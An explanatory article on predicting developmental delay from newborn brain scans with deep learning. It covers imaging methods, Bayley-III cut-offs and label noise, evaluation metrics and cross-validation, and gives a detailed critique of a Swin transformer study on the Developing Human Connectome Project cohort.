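# Predicting developmental delay from newborn brain scans with deep learning: reliability, class imbalance and clinical validation

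## Newborn brain scans, developmental tests and the terms of evaluation

Babies born very early, and babies whose brains are short of oxygen around birth, are more likely than others to have later trouble with thinking, language or movement. Many of them develop well, but in the first weeks it is hard to tell which ones will. Families usually find out at about age two, when a psychologist can give the child a developmental test. Most of these babies have some kind of brain scan long before that, and researchers now train neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on the scans to try to predict the test result. When the networks have many layers, this is called deep learning.

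Predicting developmental delay from a newborn brain scan relies on two measurements, the scan and a later test score. Both have faults that a better network would not fix, so it helps to know these faults before looking at any network's results.

### Who has a scan, and what it measures

The largest group is very preterm infants, those born before 32 weeks of pregnancy. Nearly all have head ultrasounds during intensive care, and some also have magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) at term-equivalent age, around the original due date. Ariyapadi, Garavatti and Inder (2026), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging of the Neonatal Brain*, found little consensus on which preterm infants should get an MRI. The infants in a hospital's scan archive therefore may not resemble preterm infants in general.

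A smaller group has hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE), which is disturbed brain function after a lack of oxygen and blood flow around birth. HIE affects 1 to 3 in every 1,000 births in rich countries (Romeo, Curtis and colleagues, 2026, *Preschool Outcome After Therapeutic Hypothermia in Neonatal Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy*). In moderate and severe cases, staff cool the baby's body for 72 hours to limit the damage, and an MRI usually follows within two weeks. The rest are research volunteers, many of them healthy babies born on time.

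Cranial ultrasound sends sound waves through the soft spot on the baby's head and builds a picture from the echoes. It is cheap and can be done at the bedside. It shows large bleeds and cysts well, but it shows diffuse damage to the white matter (the brain's wiring) poorly. *Neurodevelopmental Trajectories in Preterm Neonates* (Necula, Pavalache-Stoiciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies in which ultrasound identified only 12 to 27% of the children who later had cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement. False alarms were rare, because ultrasound correctly identified 96 to 98% of the children who did not develop it.

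MRI uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to draw a signal from the hydrogen in water. Structural MRI turns that signal into images of anatomy, from which software can compute the volume of each brain region. Newborn brains hold a lot of water and little myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, so the contrast between grey and white matter is roughly the reverse of that in adults. Researchers therefore need software made for this age.

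Diffusion MRI tracks the random movement of water molecules. In freshly injured tissue, the cells swell and the water moves less. Diffusion MRI often shows this within 12 hours, before structural images change. By measuring the movement in many directions, researchers can also estimate how well organised the nerve fibres are. The usual index is fractional anisotropy, which runs from 0 (water moves equally in all directions) to 1 (it moves along a single line).

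Resting-state functional MRI (fMRI) is a series of scans that tracks slow changes in blood oxygen while the baby sleeps. If the signals in two regions rise and fall together, researchers infer that the regions act together. They usually divide the brain into regions and correlate the signals from every pair. With 100 regions, this gives 4,950 correlations per baby, far more than the number of babies in most studies.

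Ariyapadi and colleagues class structural MRI and basic diffusion imaging as clinical standards, and fibre measurements, volumetry and resting-state fMRI as research tools. They put resting-state fMRI in the second group because it lacks validated clinical uses and reference values for normal babies. A deep learning model that relies on resting-state fMRI therefore requires a scan that hospitals don't currently take for treatment.

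### The Bayley-III and its cut-off

Most studies try to predict a score on the Bayley-III, the third edition of a standard test for infants and toddlers. An examiner spends 60 to 90 minutes with the child on tasks that yield cognitive, language and motor scores. Each score has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the reference sample, which for the original norms was 1,700 American children, according to the protocol of *PPREMO*, a cohort study of preterm brain structure and function. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the reference population score below 85, which is one standard deviation below the mean, and about 2% score below 70, which is two standard deviations below.

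"Delay" here means a score below 85 unless a study uses another definition. It is much more common in some domains than in others. Sun, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between neonatal brain structure and neurodevelopmental outcomes following very preterm birth*, followed 352 London children, born before 33 weeks and free of major brain lesions, to 18–24 months. Of these children, 68 (19%) had cognitive delay, 123 (35%) had language delay and 38 (11%) had motor delay.

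The cut-off is 85 because scores rose between editions of the test. On the second edition, researchers usually set the cut-off for moderate to severe delay at 70. The third edition (Bayley-III), released in 2006, gave scores up to 10 points higher, so the same cut-off identified far fewer children. Johnson, Moore and Marlow (2014), in *Using the Bayley-III to assess neurodevelopmental delay*, gave both editions to 185 children born before 27 weeks. Nineteen scored below 70 on the second edition's mental scale. A Bayley-III cut-off of 70 identified significantly fewer, while a cut-off of 85 on the cognitive and language scales agreed with the old classification for 99% of the children.

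That settles how to match the two editions, but not which of them is right. Johnson and colleagues note that the new test may underestimate delay or the old one may have overestimated it. For movement, there is some evidence that a cut-off of 85 labels too many children as impaired. *Do currently recommended Bayley-III cutoffs overestimate motor impairment*, a study of infants born before 27 weeks, found that a motor cut-off of 85 wrongly labelled 24% of the children without motor impairment, compared with 6% at a cut-off of 73.

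Bayley-III scores also depend on the reference sample. Hammerl, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative analysis of developmental outcomes in very preterm infants* that 10% of the American reference children had known developmental problems. Including them lowers the reference average, so any given performance scores higher. The German norms excluded such children. Under those norms, 13.1% of very preterm children in Innsbruck had cognitive delay at two years, close to the 17.1% who scored below 85 in an earlier group that took the older edition. The comparison is loose because the children were different, but it suggests that 85 on German norms means roughly what 85 meant on the older edition, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that their 85 matched a 70 on the older edition. Two studies that report "Bayley-III below 85" can therefore be predicting different degrees of delay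 if they use different norms.

### Why the label is imperfect

Some of the trouble is measurement error. The *PPREMO* protocol gives the cognitive score a reliability of 0.91. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability, so 15 × √0.09 = 4.5 points, and a 95% range is about 9 points either way. For any child who scores between 76 and 94, it is therefore somewhat uncertain which side of the 85-point cut-off the true score falls on. Many children score in this range. In the London cohort, the lower quartile of cognitive scores was exactly 85, but only 68 children scored below it, so at least twenty scored exactly 85 and were counted as not delayed.

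Language scores also reflect the child's circumstances. Chan, Synnes and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Differing Language Background Exposures on Bayley-III Language Assessment*, studied 6,146 Canadian children born before 29 weeks. Language scores were low in 36% overall and in 43.7% of those whose main home language was neither English nor French, most of whom took the test in English. After adjustment for social factors and other delays, the main home language no longer made a detectable difference, but the odds of a low score were still 1.45 times as high for children who heard two languages at home as for those who heard one, and 1.62 times as high for those who heard more than two. A newborn's brain scan can hardly show how many languages a child will hear at home, except through factors that correlate with it.

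A child's delay classification can also change with age. Lobo, Paul and colleagues (2014) tested 54 infants seven times between 3 and 24 months and described the resulting delay classifications as "highly unstable". In Innsbruck, the rate of cognitive delay on the Bayley-III rose from 6.4% at one year to 13.1% at two. On the older edition, by contrast, 63% of the children with motor delay at one year had normal scores at two.

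*Neurodevelopmental forecasting in preterms* (Ancora, Tarocco and colleagues, 2025) allows an estimate of how many children pass at one year but fail at two. It tested 71 Italian children born before 30 weeks and called development "altered" if any subscale score fell below 7, where 10 is average. At one year, 51 children were normal. Five of the others improved by age two, when 53 were normal, so by subtraction 3 of the original 51 (6%) had become altered. Necula and colleagues relay a much higher figure, roughly a third, from another cohort. That figure is hard to credit because over 90% of the children in that cohort had normal cognition at one year. If a third of those had become delayed, about 30% of the cohort would have been delayed at two, around double the rates of cognitive delay in Innsbruck.

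A normal result at two years doesn't rule out later impairment. In *Bayley-III Cognitive and Language Scales in Preterm Children*, which followed 105 children, cognitive delay at two identified only 29 to 39% of those who were impaired on a later test at four. *The transfusion of prematures early school age follow-up (TOP 5)*, a study protocol, gives the corresponding share for school age as around 50%. By contrast, *Preterm Neurodevelopmental Trajectories* sorted 163 very preterm children into below-average, average and above-average groups and found cognitive and language development stable from 18 months to 4.5 years. Both findings can be true, because a group's average can stay stable while many children in it cross the cutoff for impairment. But on the first cohort's figures, a network that predicted the two-year cognitive label perfectly would still miss most of the children who were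 impaired at four. *Neonatal brain MRI to prognosticate neurodevelopmental outcomes in fetal growth restricted infants* (2026), a systematic review, also concludes that 24 months is too early to detect autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or intellectual disability accurately.

### What doctors can already read from a scan

A network has to be compared with a radiologist, who can already predict a good deal about a child's development when the injury is severe. For preterm infants, radiologists use scoring systems that grade damage and poor growth in each brain region. Ariyapadi and colleagues describe a system for white matter injury with three main grades. Among the 82 infants in the system's original cohort, cerebral palsy developed in 9% of those with grade I injury, 83% with grade II and 91% with grade III.

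Most preterm infants have no such clear-cut finding. In the Italian cohort, MRI showed cystic damage to the white matter in 6 of the 18 children with altered development at age two and in none of the 53 others. A cyst therefore strongly indicated altered development, but two thirds of the affected children had none. Small white matter lesions did not help distinguish the two groups, because 70 of the 71 children had them.

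Subtler differences in brain anatomy have so far helped predict motor delay more than cognitive or language delay. Sun and colleagues excluded infants with major lesions and compared brain volumes point by point between delayed and non-delayed children. Children who later had motor delay had a smaller cerebellum (the structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement) around their due date. For cognitive and language delay, the study found no significant difference anywhere in the brain. Deep learning is meant to fill this gap. A network might detect patterns spread across many regions that a point-by-point test can miss, but the scan may also hold little information about later language. Ariyapadi and colleagues report that the most widely used preterm injury score was associated with cognition at two years, but that birth weight and the mother's education were better predictors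 by age ten.

In HIE, the worrying signs are damage to the basal ganglia and thalamus, deep structures that help control movement, and loss of the normal bright signal in a nearby bundle of motor fibres. Diffusion changes are clearest two to five days after the injury. The images then start to look more normal, at about days 5 to 7 in uncooled infants and days 8 to 12 in cooled ones, although the damage is permanent. Doctors can add spectroscopy, which measures brain chemicals in the same scanner. Ariyapadi and colleagues cite a ratio of two of these chemicals that correctly identified 88% of infants with a bad outcome and 90% of those with a good one.

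Milder injury is harder to interpret. On two of the HIE scoring systems, children with mild or moderate injury later had Bayley-III scores similar to those of children with no visible injury. Romeo and colleagues followed 105 cooled infants in Rome to preschool age and counted an IQ below 85, or impairment too severe for testing, as an adverse outcome. MRI had shown moderate-to-severe injury in 12 of the 21 children with an adverse outcome and in 11 of the 84 without one. Five of the 21 had normal scans. The infants were scanned between days 7 and 14, when diffusion changes may already have faded, which could explain some of the misses. The type of outcome probably explains more of them. Of the eight affected children with a normal scan or only white matter injury, one had cerebral palsy, and the others had autism, other developmental disorders or low cognitive scores.

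### The decisions a prediction might inform

The lowest-stakes use of these predictions is planning follow-up. According to *Neonatal Markers of Prematurity as Predictors of Permanent Childhood Hearing Loss*, British guidance already recommends closer developmental checks up to age two for children who have or are at risk of a developmental problem and were born before 30 weeks. It also covers later preterm births with a major brain lesion or moderate to severe HIE. Many of the infants in prediction studies would already qualify, so a network's forecast could change follow-up mainly for those just outside the criteria, or change how often the others are seen.

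A forecast could also get infants referred to early therapy sooner. At present, a low test score often triggers referral. In *Predictive Validity of the Bayley-III Cognitive Scores at 6 Months*, for instance, infants with delay in any domain went on to early intervention. Ariyapadi and colleagues note that documented brain injury can help a family get into therapy services with few places. Whether starting therapy earlier improves the outcome has to be tested in trials.

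Parents want to know what to expect, and a risk estimate would shape what doctors tell them. The most serious use is in severe HIE, where scan findings are already part of discussions about the goals of care, including whether to continue intensive care. A false alarm that leads to unnecessary physiotherapy takes up a family's time and worries them, but one in a decision about life support could lead to a child's death, so the accuracy required depends on the use.

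### Measuring a model's performance

In a hypothetical group of 100 infants, 10 will later show developmental delay, about the same share as had motor delay in the London cohort. A model assigns each infant a risk between 0 and 1, and the researchers flag every infant whose risk is above a chosen threshold.

| | Later delayed | Later not delayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
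| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of delayed children whom the model flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-delayed children whom it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 90, or 80%. With a lower threshold, the model flags more children in both groups, which tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

Accuracy is the share of all infants whom the model classifies correctly, here 6 + 72 out of 100, or 78%. A model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 90%, and an even higher one if delay were rarer. Balanced accuracy avoids this distortion by averaging sensitivity and specificity. It is 70% for the model in the table and 50% for the model that flags nobody, the same as for any classifier whose predictions are unrelated to the outcome.

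Parents of a flagged child will want to know how likely the model is to be right. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged children who turn out to be delayed. Here it is 6 of 24, or 25%, so three out of four alarms are false. The same measures apply to human readings of scans. In the Rome cohort, moderate-to-severe injury on MRI had a sensitivity of 57% (12 of 21), a specificity of 87% (73 of 84) and a positive predictive value of 52% (12 of 23).

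The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one delayed child and one child without a delay, in which the delayed child has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. The 10 delayed children and 90 others form 900 pairs, so if the delayed child has the higher predicted risk in 675 of them and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

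The AUC depends only on how the model ranks infants, so it does not measure whthe predicted risks are accurate. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of infants with a predicted risk of about 30% turn out to be delayed. Only a quarter of the 24 flagged infants became delayed. If their average predicted risk had been 60%, doctors who gave parents the model's figures would have overstated the risk more than twofold, however well the model ranked the children.

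### Splitting the data

Any of these figures can look excellent if researchers compute them on the infants used to train the model, because a large network can memorise a small cohort, including its noise. Researchers therefore divide the infants into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training, which design to keep and where to put the threshold. The test set should stay untouched until those choices are final, because picking the best of twenty models by their test results turns the test set into another validation set.

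When there are few infants, a single test set is very small, so many researchers use cross-validation instead. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the 100 infants into five groups of 20, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and rotate until every infant has been tested once. With 10 delayed children, each fold would have about two, and missing one would lower that fold's sensitivity by 50 percentage points. Researchers have to set thresholds and choose scan features using only the training folds, or information about the test infants leaks in. Information can also leak if one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because twins share a womb, a home and many genes. This is a risk with the Innsbruck infants, 39% of whom were multiples, unless the split keeps siblings together.

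In the Italian study, Ancora and colleagues' MRI-based model predicted development at two years with an AUC of 0.92. But they chose the best predictors from a dozen MRI features with only 18 affected children, and they don't describe testing the model on held-out infants, so the AUC will probably be lower in new babies.

"Validation" can also mean testing a model's performance, either internally or externally. Internal validation tests a model on infants held back from the cohort that supplied the training data, through either a single split or cross-validation. External validation tests a finished model, with its weights and threshold fixed, on infants from other hospitals, scanners or periods.

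## A transformer trained on newborn functional MRI from one cohort

Styll, Kim and Cha (2024), in *Swin fMRI Transformer Predicts Early Neurodevelopmental Outcomes from Neonatal fMRI*, trained a transformer to predict Bayley-III scores from resting-state fMRI. A transformer is a neural network that uses attention, a mechanism that weighs the relations between all parts of its input. Their model, SwiFT, takes the changing three-dimensional image of the brain as input, whereas most earlier methods start from a table of correlations between regions. Their results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that SwiFT "significantly outperforms baseline models in predicting cognitive, motor, and language outcomes". The cohort had so few delayed children that a clear advantage would have been hard to show for any network.

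### The infants and their scores

All the scans come from the Developing Human Connectome Project, an open dataset from St Thomas' Hospital in London. It is called the "Connectome cohort" below to distinguish it from the very preterm London children that Sun and colleagues followed. *The Developing Human Connectome Project Neonatal Data Release* (Edwards, Rueckert and colleagues, 2022) describes 783 infants, of whom 583 were healthy and born at term. Staff scanned all of them on a single MRI machine, with equipment built for newborns. The fMRI scan lasted 15 minutes, nearly always while the infant was in natural sleep, and produced 2,300 whole-brain images, one every 0.39 seconds.

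The project invited families back for a Bayley-III test 18 months after the due date. The pandemic delayed some visits, so the children's ages at testing ranged from 17 to 34 months, with a median of 18 months. A child's classification can change between 18 and 34 months, so the labels used to train the network aren't fully comparable, even though Bayley-III scores are scaled for age.

Styll and colleagues used 619 infants with usable fMRI and Bayley-III scores, which is hard to reconcile with the cohort's own records. Edwards and colleagues give 619 as the number of children who attended any follow-up, and only 602 of them completed the Bayley-III. Styll and colleagues also give two different totals for the children assessed, 739 and 725. The database may have grown since Edwards and colleagues counted. Gale-Grant, Chew and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical, socio-demographic, and parental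 correlates of early autism traits*, found 644 toddlers with a score on one of the cohort's questionnaires, where Edwards and colleagues had found 591. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to the results, but it would make the sample hard to rebuild.

About 5% of the 619 children had cognitive delay, 5% motor delay and 18% language delay. The table shows the approximate number of children with each delay, and the spread of scores that Gale-Grant and colleagues found in 536 toddlers from the same cohort.

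| | Cognitive | Language | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed children among 619 (approximate) | 31 | 111 | 31 |
| Mean score | 101.0 | 98.2 | 101.5 |
| Standard deviation | 11.1 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Variance (standard deviation squared) | 123 | 237 | 104 |

Few of these children belong to the groups whose development doctors most want to predict. In *Development of neonatal brain functional centrality and alterations associated with preterm birth*, Fenn-Moltu, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2022) selected 366 infants from the cohort with good scans and no major abnormality. Only 66 were preterm, and at most 25 were born before 32 weeks. The preterm children later averaged 99.5 on the cognitive scale, against 102.0 for the term-born children. If scores in both groups roughly follow bell curves, most of the children with cognitive delay in that sample were born at term. A network trained on the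 Connectome cohort must therefore learn mainly to distinguish a few apparently healthy term babies from several hundred others, which is a different problem from sorting very preterm infants by risk.

English was not the first language of 37% of the mothers in Gale-Grant and colleagues' sample, and Chan and colleagues found lower language scores in children who heard more than one language at home. Some of the 111 language delays may therefore reflect exposure to English more than anything visible in a brain scan.

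### From scan to prediction

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) designed the network, SwiFT, for scans of adults and older children. Earlier researchers who applied deep learning to fMRI mostly used one of two methods. Some averaged the signal within a few hundred predefined brain regions, which makes the data manageable but may blur differences between individuals. Others handled space and time separately, with one network for each brain image and another for the sequence of images. SwiFT takes the whole sequence and handles space and time together.

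The input is a series of brain images, each 96 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide in every direction. SwiFT divides each image into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cubes, or patches. Each patch is six voxels wide and contains 216 voxels. Every image in the series is divided the same way, so the patches form a four-dimensional grid, with three dimensions of space and one of time.

A linear layer then turns the 216 numbers in each patch into a new list of numbers, called a token. Training sets the layer's weights, so the token can keep whatever combinations of voxels help the prediction. SwiFT also adds a code for each token's position, since attention alone doesn't account for order or place.

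In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each of the other tokens. It rescales these products into positive weights that sum to one, takes the weighted average of the values, and adds the result to the original token. This lets a patch in the left motor cortex pick up information from the right motor cortex one second later in the scan, if training has made that pairing useful.

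A sequence of 20 images, for example, has 81,920 tokens, so comparing each with every other would take about 6.7 billion comparisons per layer. SwiFT avoids this by computing attention only within small four-dimensional windows. If the windows are four tokens wide in each dimension, each holds 256 tokens, and the total falls to about 21 million comparisons.

If the windows stayed fixed, neighbouring patches on either side of a window's edge would never exchange information. SwiFT therefore shifts all the windows by half their width in each dimension in the next layer, so that the old edges fall inside the new windows. The "Swin" in the name is short for "shifted window". Alternating the two layouts lets information spread gradually across the brain and through time.

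Between stages, SwiFT merges the tokens of eight neighbouring patches (2 × 2 × 2). It joins them into one long list and compresses the list with another linear layer into a token twice as long as each original. The number of tokens per image drops from 4,096 to 512, then 64, then 8, and each token covers a larger part of the brain. SwiFT doesn't merge tokens across time, so every image keeps its own. By the final stage, the 20-image example has only 160 tokens, few enough for SwiFT to drop the windows and compare all of them directly.

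The output head averages the remaining tokens and passes the average through a small network. For classification, the head produces a risk of delay, and for regression it produces an estimated Bayley-III score.

### Adapting the network to a small cohort

This kind of network normally needs far more than 619 examples. Styll and colleagues cite the limited newborn data as a challenge, and they made two changes to address it.

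One step was to simplify the scans with group independent component analysis (group ICA). The signal in each voxel mixes many sources, including brain networks, heartbeat, breathing and head movement. ICA approximates the scan as the sum of a limited set of spatial patterns, each with its own time course. In matrix form, the scan X (time points by voxels) is approximately A × S, where each row of S is a spatial pattern and the matching column of A gives that pattern's strength over time. The patterns are as statistically independent of each other as possible. In group ICA, researchers pool many infants' scans and find one set of patterns for all of them.

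This removes a lot of noise, but Kim and colleagues had built SwiFT to work directly on brain images because they thought that extracting features by hand could lose essential information. Group ICA is a form of feature extraction, and because 95% of the infants had no cognitive delay, the shared patterns will mostly describe typical babies. An unusual pattern of activity in a handful of delayed children could be lost before the data reaches the transformer.

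The other change was pretraining, in which a network first learns from a larger dataset and then continues on the small one. Styll and colleagues pretrained SwiFT on scans of adults and adolescents. In the original SwiFT work, Kim and colleagues used a type of pretraining that needs no test scores or diagnoses. They took two short pieces from each person's scan and trained the network to give similar outputs for pieces from the same person and different outputs for pieces from different people. For each person, the quantity to minimise is

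−log [ h(a, b) / Σ h(a, c) ]

where a and b are the outputs for the two pieces, c runs over the outputs for everyone else's pieces in the batch, and h is the exponential of the cosine similarity between two outputs. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to anyone else's output. A network that can do this has learned something about stable differences between brains, which might also help it predict development.

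Pretraining helped only marginally with newborns. One likely reason is the difference in age. Kim and colleagues worked with three large collections of scans from 9,128 children aged about ten, 1,084 young adults and 5,935 middle-aged and older adults. A newborn's brain differs from the brains of all these groups in size, tissue contrast and functional organisation. Edwards and colleagues urge caution in comparing the Connectome cohort directly with adult data because newborns' functional networks are probably too immature to match adult ones. Pretraining on newborns would avoid the mismatch, but the cohort has only 818 usable fMRI sessions, including repeat scans, so it could add few scans to those of the 619 infants with scores.

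Styll and colleagues also tried two ways of predicting cognition, language and movement outcomes. In single-label prediction, they trained a separate network for each outcome. In multi-label prediction, they trained one network with three outputs that shared all layers up to the head. Sharing can help when outcomes have common causes, because the network can then use features learned from the 111 children with language delay to predict cognitive delay, which only 31 children had. It can hurt if language scores depend largely on the home, because the shared layers may then fit noise. For the classification tasks, they used a focal loss, a training rule that gives more weight to infants who are hard to classify.

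### SwiFT against the other networks

The study compared SwiFT with several existing models using five-fold cross-validation and reported the mean and spread of each result across the folds. One of these models, BrainNetCNN, is an older neural network for brain connections. It takes the correlations between pairs of regions and applies filters that combine the connections of neighbouring points in the brain network. It therefore ignores the order of events in the scan, which SwiFT is meant to use.

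The difference in AUC for cognitive delay was not significant (p = 0.413). If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. The result contradicts the abstract's blanket claim of significant improvement, at least for this outcome and measure. The cohort included 31 children with cognitive delay, so the test could detect only a large difference, and its result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

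Suppose a model had an AUC of 0.70 for cognitive delay, with 31 delayed children and about 490 others in the test data. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.59 to 0.81. In a single fold with six delayed children, the interval would run from about 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. For language delay, with 111 affected children, the interval over all folds would be 0.64 to 0.76. Comparing two networks on the same infants cancels part of this noise, since both will do poorly on some of the same children, but chance could still easily produce differences of a few hundredths in cognitive or motor AUC.

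The spread over five folds is also an unreliable measure of this uncertainty. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their infants, so the five results are not independent. A test that treats them as independent will tend to give p-values that are too small. The non-significant cognitive result is therefore easy to believe, but any significant result with a p-value just under 0.05 deserves a little more scepticism.

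BrainNetCNN predicted the cognitive score itself with a lower mean squared error than SwiFT, so the cognitive results give little reason to prefer SwiFT, the more complicated network. SwiFT may do better on language or movement, where the authors also claim improvement, but saying that it "significantly outperforms" on all three outcomes hides BrainNetCNN's lower error on the cognitive score.

### How low a squared error has to be

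The squared error is the square of the difference between a child's predicted and actual score. Averaged over children, it gives a ranking of models, but a ranking among models that all fail is of no use. The simplest competitor is a rule that ignores the scan and gives every child the cohort's average score. Its mean squared error equals the variance of the scores, which from the figures in the table is about 123 for cognition, 237 for language and 104 for movement. A network whose error is above these values has learned nothing useful about individual children, even if it beats every other network. (The figures are approximate, because the 536 toddlers are not exactly the same children as the 619.)

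The Bayley-III's official standard deviation of 15, which implies a variance of 225, is the wrong baseline for this cohort. It would make a cognitive error of 150 look like a one-third improvement over guessing, when giving every child the cohort's average score would produce a smaller error. Similarly narrow spreads occur outside the Connectome cohort. *Use of term reference infants in assessing the developmental outcome*, a multicentre study, found standard deviations of 11.2 for cognition and 10.9 for movement among healthy term-born children, though 16.0 for language. The official spread is wider partly because the reference sample included children with developmental problems.

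A good model could reduce the squared error from 123 to roughly 20 at best, because the test itself has a measurement error of about 4.5 points. Simpler analyses suggest that real models will stay much closer to 123. *Neonatal brain dynamic functional connectivity in term and preterm infants* (França, Ciarrusta and colleagues, 2024) related the changing patterns of brain activity in 305 infants from the cohort to their later scores. Babies whose sensorimotor regions were more synchronised had lower cognitive and motor scores at 18 months. The association was statistically solid (t = −3.2 for cognition), but a t-value of that size in 305 children corresponds to only about 3% of the variance left after the other factors in the analysis. On its own, it would reduce the squared error from 123 to about 119.

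Other measures from the same scans have had mixed success. Fenn-Moltu and colleagues found no relation between how strongly each point in the brain was connected to the rest and outcome at 18 months. Dan Wu's group found in *Brain structural and functional connectivity converge prenatally but diverge after birth* (2026) that the match between a newborn's structural and functional connections was associated with later cognition and language. These scans do seem to contain some information about development, but associations across a group are far from accurate forecasts for individuals.

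A low squared error also does little to show that a model can detect delay. Suppose a model's predictions correlated at 0.3 with cognitive scores, a respectable result. If the model were well calibrated, its squared error would be about 112 and its predictions would have a standard deviation of only 3.3 points around the mean of 101. The cut-off of 85 would lie almost five standard deviations below the average prediction, so the model would almost never predict a score in the delayed range. Researchers could still flag the infants with the lowest predictions, but they would have to choose a separate threshold and test how many delayed children it identified.

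### The 100 infants who never left the training set

Styll and colleagues kept 100 typically developing infants in the training data for every fold, so they never tested the network on these infants. Presumably they did this to give the network consistent examples of typical development. The other 519 infants rotated through the test folds, about 104 per fold.

The rule raises the share of children with delays in the test folds, though it doesn't leak test infants into training. All 31 children with cognitive delay are still in the test folds while 100 typical children are missing, so the share with cognitive delay rises from 5% to 6%, and the share with language delay from 18% to about 21%. This affects measures that depend on prevalence, such as positive predictive value. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, the positive predictive value for cognitive delay would be about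 16% in the test folds and 14% in the full cohort.

The effect on AUC and specificity depends on how typical the 100 infants were. If they were a random sample of the children without delay, both measures should be the same on average as without the rule. If they were clear-cut cases, such as term-born babies who later scored well on everything, the remaining test infants are harder to classify than the whole cohort, and the results may understate SwiFT's performance. The rule therefore doesn't necessarily inflate the results, but it does make the test folds unrepresentative of the cohort. A hospital also could not reproduce the arrangement, because nobody knows at birth which babies will develop typically.

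The rule also causes a smaller statistical problem. With 100 infants in every training set, any two training sets share about 80% of their infants instead of 75%, which makes the results from the five folds even less independent. Reporting results with and without the rule would be a simple remedy.

### Brain maps without the mistakes

Styll and colleagues also produced maps of the brain areas that most influenced SwiFT's predictions. They used a method called Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad Squared. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input, such as a blank image, and changes it in small steps into the infant's actual scan. At each step, it measures how much the prediction would change if a given voxel changed slightly. The importance of voxel i is

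(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

where x is the scan, x′ the neutral input and F the network's output. These values tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad Squared repeats the calculation on many copies of the scan with random noise added, squares the results and averages them. Squaring removes the sign. The finished map shows where the input mattered, but not whether a stronger signal there raised or lowered the predicted risk.

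The maps exclude misclassified infants. This is reasonable for illustrating what the network does when it works, but it removes the infants who could reveal that the network relies on the wrong thing. If SwiFT highlighted the same areas in the infants it got wrong, attention to those areas would not explain its successes. The exclusion also makes the maps mostly reflect typical babies. With the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier example, the network would correctly classify about 19 children with cognitive delay and 390 without, so children without delay would make up about 95% of an average over all of them.

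If the highlighted areas match regions already linked to cognition, language or movement, that is mildly reassuring, since a map concentrated outside the brain or along its edges would suggest that the network was picking up artefacts. But the match is weak evidence for anything more, because studies have linked so much of the brain to cognition that almost any map would have some support in the literature. The comparison would be a stronger test if the researchers named the expected regions beforehand and checked that a network trained on shuffled scores did not highlight them too.

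Adult anatomy is also an uncertain guide to a newborn's brain function. *The Developing Human Connectome Project*, an analysis of 337 infants from the cohort, found adult-like networks for movement, vision and hearing, but no complete forerunner of the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together in resting adults. If a map for newborns highlights parts of that network, the result can't simply be interpreted as it would be in an adult.

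A network could highlight plausible brain regions for a misleading reason. França and colleagues found that activity in the sensorimotor regions changes with the baby's age at the scan, and Fenn-Moltu and colleagues found that preterm birth alters connectivity in motor and visual regions. A network that had learned only to estimate how mature a baby was, or whether it had been born early, could therefore produce a map that highlights motor and visual areas.

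### Shortcuts and the limits of one cohort

Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which the network predicts the outcome from something that happens to go along with it in the training data. In their review *Deep Learning in Infant Functional Neuroimaging*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that transformers need a lot of data and are vulnerable to shortcuts based on hospital, age, missing data or scan quality. SwiFT's data came from one hospital and one scanner, so it had no differences between sites to exploit, but the other shortcuts remain possible. In Fenn-Moltu and colleagues' sample, the preterm babies were scanned an average of one week earlier in development than the term babies and moved less in the scanner. Movement is therefore associated with prematurity, which is somewhat predictive of outcome.

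Knowing whether a baby was preterm doesn't help much in predicting delay in this cohort. Based on the average scores and spreads that Fenn-Moltu and colleagues give for the two groups, a model using only preterm status would have an AUC of about 0.6 for cognitive delay and 0.54 for language delay. These estimates are rough, but they are a more demanding baseline than 0.5. A network with a cognitive AUC of 0.6 might add nothing to what is already on the baby's chart. One that reached 0.8 would be using other information, which could still be a different shortcut. The direct test is to give a simple model the gestational age, age at scan, sex and amount of head movement, and check how much the fMRI adds.

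Cross-validation within one cohort can show whether newborn scans hold information about later scores, though only for similar babies scanned in a similar way. A result clearly above the baseline is good evidence that they do, provided researchers prevent leaks between training and test infants, including through repeat scans of the same baby. The Connectome cohort is well suited to this test because its scans are longer and cleaner than most. A negative result would also be informative, since a signal too weak to find in these scans would probably be even harder to find in routine ones.

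The same qualities make it risky to assume that a positive result would hold at other hospitals. The scanning sequence, head coil and motion-correction software were all developed for this project, and a network can come to depend on the noise and resolution they produce. Testing within the cohort would not reveal this dependence, because every infant was scanned and processed in the same way. Using more folds, or repeating the cross-validation with different random splits, would only give a steadier estimate of performance at St Thomas'.

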